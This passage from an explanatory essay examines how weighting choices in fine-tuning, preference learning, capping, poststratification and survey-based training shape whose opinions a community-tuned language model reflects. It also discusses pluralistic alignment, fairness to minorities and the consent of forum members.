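B wins 400 of the 520 comparisons, or 77%, so B's best-fitting reward is higher than A's by ln(400 ÷ 120), or 1.20. If every rater counted once, A's reward would be higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or 0.41. The reward model reverses the majority's preference for the same reason that next-word training follows the post average.

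The next stage can turn a modest gap into near certainty. Direct preference optimisation has a setting, β, that controls how closely the tuned model stays to its starting point. If the model began with equal probabilities for the two answers, the training objective is lowest when

odds of B over A = (wins for B ÷ wins for A)^(1 ÷ β)

Zhang and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.05 in their experiments, which raises the ratio to the 20th power. The 400 wins to 120 would then become odds of nearly 29 billion to one in favour of B. Real training moves towards these odds but stops long before reaching them. Counting each rater once would be fairer, but it would only change which answer wins. The odds would be about 3,300 to one in favour of A, so the forty people who prefer B would practically never see their answer.

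### Several answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the winner also depends on which other answers raters see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the data omit something that affects people's choices, such as who they are, rewards learned from the data rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up.

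Suppose sixty of a hundred raters like a heavy marijuana tax best, then a modest one, then none. The other forty like a modest tax best, then none, then a heavy one. Each rater compares every pair once.

| | Wins against heavy | Wins against modest | Wins against none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tax | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Modest tax | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| No tax | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

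The modest tax gets the highest reward, although 60% of the raters prefer a heavy tax to either alternative. The rule helps the minority here because the modest tax is their first choice and everyone else's second. But this result depends on including "no tax" among the answers, though nobody ranks it first. Without that option, the heavy tax would win by 60 to 40.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the sixty pretended to prefer no tax to a modest one, the modest tax's average would fall to 40%, no tax would rise to 50% and the heavy tax would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count creates this incentive. Forum users could similarly downvote a reasonable compromise to help their favourite win, and people who vote often would have the most opportunities to do so.

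Minorities with a lot at stake do badly under this rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its users' preferences. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from hearing about the grant, while the rest gain 10, mentioning it brings an average benefit of 1.2 points per user but loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, since a mild preference and a strong need produce the same choice.

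PRISM's slider records some of that intensity, but one person's 90 may mean the same as another's 70. Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. On the HH data, this method attributed much more of the variation to missing information when they mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings than when they kept them apart. A researcher could use it to detect disagreement among a forum's voters without knowing who voted, but not to identify which members are on which side.

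### Answers that nobody offers

Raters can choose only from the answers they are shown, so a narrow set can hide their disagreements. To test how narrow the usual sets are, Zhang and colleagues had YouGov ask 15,000 people in the same five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values and whether they stressed security or self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

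That figure leaves out all the times participants picked the standard answer from Llama-3.3-70B, which was always one of the four choices. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. So the usual style of answer fits people's preferences better than the 41% suggests, at least for Americans, though participants may have picked it more for its writing than for its values.

When a model writes four answers independently, it often produces four versions of the same one. Only 15% of such sets included an answer with traditional values. Zhang and colleagues raised that to 60% by asking a model to write all four together and make them "represent diverse values". They then had GPT-4o stand in for a traditional rater by picking the more traditional answer from each set, and trained models on its choices. Llama-3.1-8B trained on the deliberately varied answers gave a more traditional answer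 than the original model in 81% of comparisons. When it was trained on independently written answers, the figure was 49%, about the 50% expected if training had no effect.

Ratings from a fair sample of a forum's members can still misrepresent their values, because members rate only the answers they are shown. If a general model writes those answers, opinions peculiar to the forum may never come up, and members will appear to agree with the general public. Answers taken from the forum's own comments would be more varied, but they would leave out opinions that members don't post.

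## Correcting the data and choosing whom to represent

A researcher who has only a forum's posts can still choose how much weight to give each one. Weighting them so that every author counts equally changes the result from an average over posts to an average over authors. Estimating the average over all members also requires information about members who don't post. Whether to aim for that average depends on what the model is for and what is fair to the members.

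### Limiting what each author contributes

A cap limits the number of posts kept from each author. In the invented forum, 90 authors have 5 posts each and 10 have 200 each.

| Most posts per author | Posts kept | Share that favour view A |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2,450 | 74.5% |
| 50 | 950 | 65.8% |
| 20 | 650 | 59.2% |
| 5 | 500 | 53.0% |

The alternative is to keep every post and multiply its training loss by 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of posts its author wrote. Each author then has a total weight of 1, and the model aims at

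p(x) = (sum over authors of pᵢ(x)) ÷ (number of authors)

This also moves the target from 74.5% to 53% and raises the effective number of authors from about 15 to 100, but the model learns much less from each of the 2,000 posts by heavy posters. By the same effective-sample-size formula, the 2,450 weighted posts carry about as much information as 554 equally weighted posts, only slightly more than the 500 that a cap of 5 leaves.

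Privacy researchers have measured how capping each person's contribution affects a model's performance. They use caps because a model can more easily reveal private details about someone who supplied a lot of its training text. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tuned GPT-2 on emails from the energy company Enron. The full training set had about 240,000 emails, with a median of 2 per sender and a maximum of 5,049. Privacy methods usually add random noise during training, but the researchers also did runs without noise, which isolate the effect of the cap. Perplexity (lower is better) was 23.00 with a cap of 2 emails per sender, 19.88 with 5 and 19.53 with 10. A cap of 2 keeps at most about 15% of the emails, so some loss is unsurprising, and raising the cap from 5 to 10 gained little.

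Which posts the researcher keeps also matters. When Chua and colleagues trained with noise, keeping each sender's longest emails gave the best predictions. But a random choice is safer for representing opinions, because people may write at length only about what makes them angry.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, suggests using the median number of examples per user as the cap. On the invented forum the median is 5, which gives exactly the author average. But in the five subreddits that Goyal, Pal and colleagues counted, about 63% of authors posted only once, so the median is 1 and the researcher would keep only one post from each author. Conversations are harder to cap because each one contains several people's words. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) presents an algorithm that keeps as many of these shared records as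 it can without letting anyone exceed the cap.

Chua and colleagues also tested a method that gives authors nearly equal weight without discarding posts in advance. At each training step, the software draws a batch of users, averages the model adjustments calculated from several of each user's records, and then averages the results across users.

The best evidence that weighting users equally brings results closer to a whole population comes from older work on Twitter. In *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions*, Giorgi, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2018) predicted statistics for up to 2,041 American counties from the words and topics in their residents' tweets. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual figures.

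| What counts equally | Income | Education | Life satisfaction | Heart disease deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tweet | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Each word | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Each user | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The official figures describe all residents, including those who never tweet, so the study comes closer to testing against the member average than most studies of community-tuned models do. But the researchers used regression on word counts and predicted differences between counties rather than opinions.

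Most of the gain came from reducing the influence of extremely prolific accounts. When the researchers counted words equally but removed everyone with more than 500 tweets, the correlation for income was 0.81. Removing everyone with more than 50 tweets brought it back down to 0.73. Weighting users equally helped less when data were scarce. With a tenth of the tweets, it beat counting all words equally on only two of the four measures, partly because the researchers had dropped users with fewer than 30 tweets to measure each person reliably.

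Equal weights also cause problems on a forum. A hostile visitor who comments once counts as much as a member who has answered questions for ten years, and someone with five accounts counts five times. To weight members equally, the researcher also has to count only their posts on the subject being studied. Suppose, as before, that the heavy posters wrote only 20 of their 200 posts about the tax. If nᵢ includes their posts about tomatoes, each heavy poster gets a tenth of a light poster's weight on the tax, and the target is 50.3% instead of 53%.

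### Poststratification

Equal weights still leave out everyone who never posted. Pollsters have a standard method for samples that don't resemble the population, called poststratification. The researcher sorts authors into groups, such as men and women, and gives each person in a group the weight

weight = group's share of the members ÷ group's share of the authors

Suppose that 80 of the invented forum's 100 authors are men and 20 are women, and that 48 of the men (60%) and 5 of the women (25%) hold view A. If half of the members are women, each man gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, and each woman gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. The estimate is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25% = 42.5%. To tune a model towards this estimate, the researcher multiplies the loss on each post by the author's group weight and divides by nᵢ.

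This estimate of 42.5% is close to the true member average of 41.3%, but the method works only if silent members resemble the members of the same sex who post. If 30% of the silent men and 10% of the silent women held view A, the member average would be 22.7%, and the estimate would still be 42.5%. Errors for men and women can also cancel out in the average. If 40% of silent members of each sex held view A, the member average would be exactly 41.3%, but 39% of all women on the forum would hold the view, not 25%. A researcher who asked the model what women on the forum thought would get a badly wrong answer.

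The estimate is also less stable, because each woman now counts four times as much as each man. The effective number of authors falls from 100 to 64. If only one author had been a woman, her opinion would have determined half of the result.

Weighting by sex or age helps only if those traits capture what separates people who post from people who don't. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, no demographic characteristic significantly predicted silence, but lurkers were more likely to find the discussions toxic. A researcher could weight by tolerance of hostility instead, but would have to survey the members to find out how common it is, and the same survey could ask for their opinions directly.

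Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tried poststratification on the tweets of 6.06 million people. They estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from their language, then reweighted users to match the census figures for their county. Standard reweighting methods did not improve predictions of health and life satisfaction, and often made them worse, partly because the estimates varied less than people's real characteristics do and some counties had hardly any users from certain groups. After the researchers adjusted for both problems, the share of variation between counties that the predictions explained was on average 17.8% higher than without reweighting.

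Poststratification would be harder for a forum, since it has no census, but the method does not need accurate predictions about individuals. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), which models people's judgements of how offensive various texts are, finds that demographic information is more useful for estimating the judgements of groups and whole populations than for predicting an individual's.

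### Training on survey answers

Surveying members removes the need to guess what the silent ones think. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* reports the largest test of training a model on survey results, using a new dataset called SubPOP. The dataset has 3,229 training questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and 133 test questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. For each question, it gives the share of each of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hindus and people with incomes below $30,000, that chose each option, for a total of about 70,000 group-question pairs.

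The model reads the group's description and the question, and gives a probability to the letter of each option. If h is the share of the group that chose an option and m is the model's probability for it, training minimises

loss = sum over options of h × ln(h ÷ m)

This is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the target frequencies come from survey answers rather than from posts. Pew also calculates weights that adjust for people who were less likely to be sampled or to respond. Each group supplies the same number of training examples, so large groups don't outweigh small ones.

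The researchers tested the models on about 500 Pew questions on contentious subjects that were not in the training data. They measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real ones.

| Model | Distance with the best prompt | Distance after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 |
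| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 |

Dividing the probability equally among the options gives a distance of 0.178, and a fresh sample of the same respondents gives 0.031. Tuning closed nearly half of the gap between Llama-2-7B's best prompted result and the best possible one. The distances fell by 32% to 40%, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 46%. The gains were similar on the General Social Survey and for age groups absent from the training data.

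More data would help, but slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the improvement, and the researchers estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times the full dataset to reach a distance of 0.07. No forum's members will answer that many questions. A researcher would probably have to train on national surveys, add whatever answers the forum's members had given, and hope that the model generalised. A forum is a less familiar kind of group than people over 65, so success with new age groups is only modestly encouraging.

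Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same kind of loss on World Values Survey results from 65 countries. They trained seven models on 46 of the countries and tested them on the remaining countries and on new questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, similarity to the real answers rose from 0.61 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were lower on new questions (about 0.78) than on new countries (about 0.89).

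Cao and colleagues then replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. The tuned Llama still scored 0.79. About four-fifths of its improvement therefore came from learning how people answer such questions in general, and the rest from using the country named in the prompt. The models' answers also varied less from country to country than people's do. A model tuned on surveys of several forums could score well while giving much the same answers for each.

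Surveys include lurkers and count everyone once. A confidential survey also gives people less reason to hide an unpopular opinion. But Pew does not ask about what a forum's members argue over among themselves, such as whether beginners' questions belong there or whether a moderator went too far. Survey answers also don't capture the forum's language. Cao and colleagues' models can only predict what share of people will give each answer, so they couldn't explain in members' own words why most members oppose a tax. A researcher could tune a model on posts for the language and on survey answers for the opinions, though the posts might then shift the model's opinions back towards those of the heavy posters.

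Some people also decline to answer. Cao and colleagues dropped the "refuse to answer" option because respondents rarely chose it. No dataset can include answers from people who ignored the invitation, and lurkers who stay out of a forum's discussions may well ignore its surveys too. Paying them would probably help, as it helped modestly when Oswald and colleagues paid people to post.

Other researchers correct the model instead of the data. In *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that when models answered as 500 different people, their internal representations of those people became more alike in the upper layers. They therefore added a vector for each characteristic, such as religion or education, at a chosen layer, along with random noise so that two people with the same characteristics would still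 differ. This made the answers more varied and brought them closer to World Values Survey results. The researchers computed the vectors from the model's own answers when it played people with each characteristic, so the method can counteract variance collapse but adds no new information about what lurkers think.

### Which average each kind of pluralism needs

Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values instead of averaging those values into one set. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three forms in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and each requires something different from a community-tuned model.

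An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The exact averages matter less here than whether each opinion appears in the data, and no weighting can recover an opinion that only lurkers hold. The averages do matter if the researcher sets a minimum level of support. With a threshold of 30% on the invented forum, a researcher who counted posts would exclude opposition to a high tax, because only 25.5% of posts express it, although 58.7% of members hold it. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has. If the model is meant to represent a forum's members, that figure should be the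 member average.

A *steerable* model adopts whatever perspective the user asks for. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steering, since a model can be steered to one user's values as well as to a culture's. If the user wants the typical member's opinion, the member average matters. If the user wants to know how someone who posts on the forum would respond, the author average matters. If the user wants the best case against the tax, no average matters, and the heavy posters' long arguments may be the most useful part of the data.

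Steering should make a model match a community's reasons as well as its choices. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which applies the idea to organisations' decision policies, finds that in one domain, models made similarly accurate decisions even though they differed widely in how closely they followed the intended policy. A model could likewise pick a forum's preferred option for reasons its members would reject.

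A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. For a forum, the target is the member average if that population is all the members, or the author average if it is only those who post. The post average is the right target for simulating what a reader will see in future threads. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism descriptive. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributional model will often express a harmful opinion if that opinion is common.

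Sorensen and colleagues suggest that training on more text from the target population should help, because cross-entropy teaches a model how that population's speech is distributed. This works if people write equal amounts. On the invented forum, more text from the same authors in the same proportions would leave the target at 74.5%. Starting from a model without instruction tuning should help too. In their tests, Gemma 7B's distance from American survey answers was 0.36 before instruction tuning and 0.52 after it.

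### Community-tuned models as components

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) uses community-tuned models to pursue all three forms. The researchers tuned six copies of Mistral-7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material, with separate copies for news and Reddit. When a user asks a larger model a question, each of the six writes a comment on it. The larger model then does one of three things:

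- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments in one response.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its response on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it calculates a set of answer probabilities after reading each comment, and the system averages them using a weight for each community.

The community weights might be the proportions of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents. The table gives results for ChatGPT.

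| Test | ChatGPT alone | Asked for diverse perspectives | With the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a value supports or opposes an action, or could do either | 60.0% | 65.9% | 73.0% |
| Giving an American group's most common survey answer | 53.1% | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| Distance from the spread of answers in various countries (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.316 |

Across all the larger models tested, responses covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. The system also makes it easy to add a missing community. When the researchers added a model tuned on descriptions of Asian culture, the distance from survey answers in Asian countries fell by 5.2%. Adding one for African culture reduced the distance in African countries by 6.7%. In both cases, results for other countries did not get notably worse.

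However, the larger model has considerable influence over what users read. Its summaries reflected only about half of the six models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material that none of the six had supplied.

In a later, less favourable test, the SubPOP researchers ran the system on American survey questions. It got the most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for prompting alone. But its predicted distribution of answers was 0.285 away from the real one, much worse than the 0.178 from giving every answer equal probability. The researchers attribute this to the focus on finding the most likely answer and to variance collapse in instruction-tuned models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) drops the components and trains one small model to present several perspectives.

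The community weights also cannot correct unequal posting inside a community. Suppose the system combines the invented forum with another of the same size, where 20% of members and 20% of posts favour a high tax. With equal weights, the combined support for a high tax should be 30.7%, but models that had learned each forum's post average would give 47.3%.

### One member, one voice?

Sorensen and colleagues propose evaluating models against a *jury*, a set of people whose ratings the model should satisfy, but deliberately leave open who should be on it. A jury can represent a population or people with particular expertise, or it can amplify particular perspectives.

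One argument for counting every member once is that someone who asks the model what a forum thinks about a tax will take the answer to describe the forum's members, as they would a poll. Another is that hostility or intimidation may keep some members quiet, so silence is a poor reason to discount them. Weighting people by how much they post gives extra influence to those who tolerate hostility, including the people who cause it.

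But without the people who post, there would be no forum to read. A regular who answers strangers' questions every evening has a stronger claim to speak for it than someone who subscribed in 2015 and never came back. If every account counts equally, the forum's opinion may be mostly that of people who no longer visit. Counting only recent visitors solves part of this problem, but it still gives someone who reads for five minutes a month the same say as someone who has spent years there.

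Knowledge is another reason to weight members unequally. Most members of a gardening forum may be beginners, and a model that matched the average member would give beginners' advice about tomato blight. Members who know more should count for more on questions that have a right answer, but not on how high a tax should be. An expert on black markets can estimate how many people would evade a high tax, but has no special authority on whether the revenue would be worth the evasion.

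One reason to give more weight to people who uphold a group's norms is that those norms partly define the group. If a forum requires evidence for every claim, a model that averages in visitors who ignore the rule would not represent the forum well. But moderators and regulars decide which norms to enforce, and Zhao and colleagues found that people were less willing to share minority opinions on subreddits where moderators removed more posts. Giving extra weight to people who follow the rules could therefore further advantage the forum's current majority.

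All of these arguments are stronger than the argument for weighting people by how many posts they write, as ordinary fine-tuning does. Volume is a poor measure of contribution or knowledge. On Naver News, the most prolific commenters were also the most hostile, and an automated account can post more than any person. Someone who thinks regular posters deserve some extra influence could weight each author by √nᵢ, the square root of their post count. A heavy poster on the invented forum would then count about 6 times as much as a light poster instead of 40 times, and the target would be 62.4%.

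When a model is meant to report members' opinions, the natural default is to count each member once. A model that gives practical advice can reasonably favour people who know the subject. One that helps moderators can favour the community's norms, provided its users know that it does not represent the membership as a whole.

### Minorities inside the community

Counting members equally does not protect those who are outvoted. What happens to them depends on how the researcher combines people's preferences. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules with a setting, α, that controls how much the rule dislikes inequality. If r is a member's rating of an answer,

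welfare = (mean of r^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined when α is 1, but its limit there is the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied member counts. Suppose the 413 supporters of a high tax give it a 10, a modest tax a 6 and no tax a 2, while the 587 opponents give the same options a 2, a 6 and a 10.

| Answer | Average (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Lowest rating (α = ∞) |
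|---|---|---|---|
| High tax | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Modest tax | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| No tax | 6.7 | 5.1 | 2 |

The average favours no tax, and the other two rules favour the compromise. All three count every member once, but they require ratings that mean the same thing from person to person. A fanatic who rates everything 0 or 10 has more influence on the average than someone who uses only the middle of the scale. The rule based on the lowest rating gives a near-veto to any single member who refuses to compromise.

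A researcher can also give a minority extra weight on purpose. Sorensen and colleagues note that under-represented users sometimes face extra harassment online, and suggest that a community's moderation algorithm could follow the judgments of a jury that features them. The people most exposed to abuse would then have more say over what counts as abuse. That reasoning is hard to extend to every question, and somebody has to decide which minorities qualify, since liberals who visit r/Conservative to argue are also a minority there.

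*Modular Pluralism* adds a separate model for a missing community. This could also work for a minority within a forum, if its members have posted enough to train a model. Self-silencing makes that unlikely for the minorities who need it most. *Modular Pluralism* also warns that hateful fringe communities might seek better representation. In such a community, or in one that promotes eating disorders, a faithful model of the majority could do harm, and the members who most need to be represented may be the few who are trying to leave.

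### Consent

People who post on a forum usually write for its other readers. Someone who agrees to let strangers read a comment about their debts or diet has not necessarily agreed to let a model imitate it or answer questions on their behalf. Permission from the platform or the moderators is not enough, because neither can speak for each member. Some forums have shown their reluctance by refusing even He and colleagues' survey questions.

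Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment know they are rating answers for research. A researcher studying a forum could also recruit consenting members, but the sample would be less representative if some kinds of members refused more often than others. If 20 of the invented forum's 45 light posters who oppose a high tax withdrew their posts, the author average would rise from 53% to 66%. Poststratification could correct this only if the researcher knew something about those who withdrew.

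Corrections can also intrude on the people they are meant to include. Estimating someone's income from their tweets, as Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues did, reveals something the person may have chosen not to mention. On the invented forum, weighting posts by 1/nᵢ makes each of a light poster's comments count 40 times as much as a heavy poster's, which probably makes the model more likely to memorise the light poster's comments. If someone posted only once, about something painful, the model could repeat it. Lurkers don't face this risk, but claiming that a model includes their opinions attributes views to people who chose not to state any.
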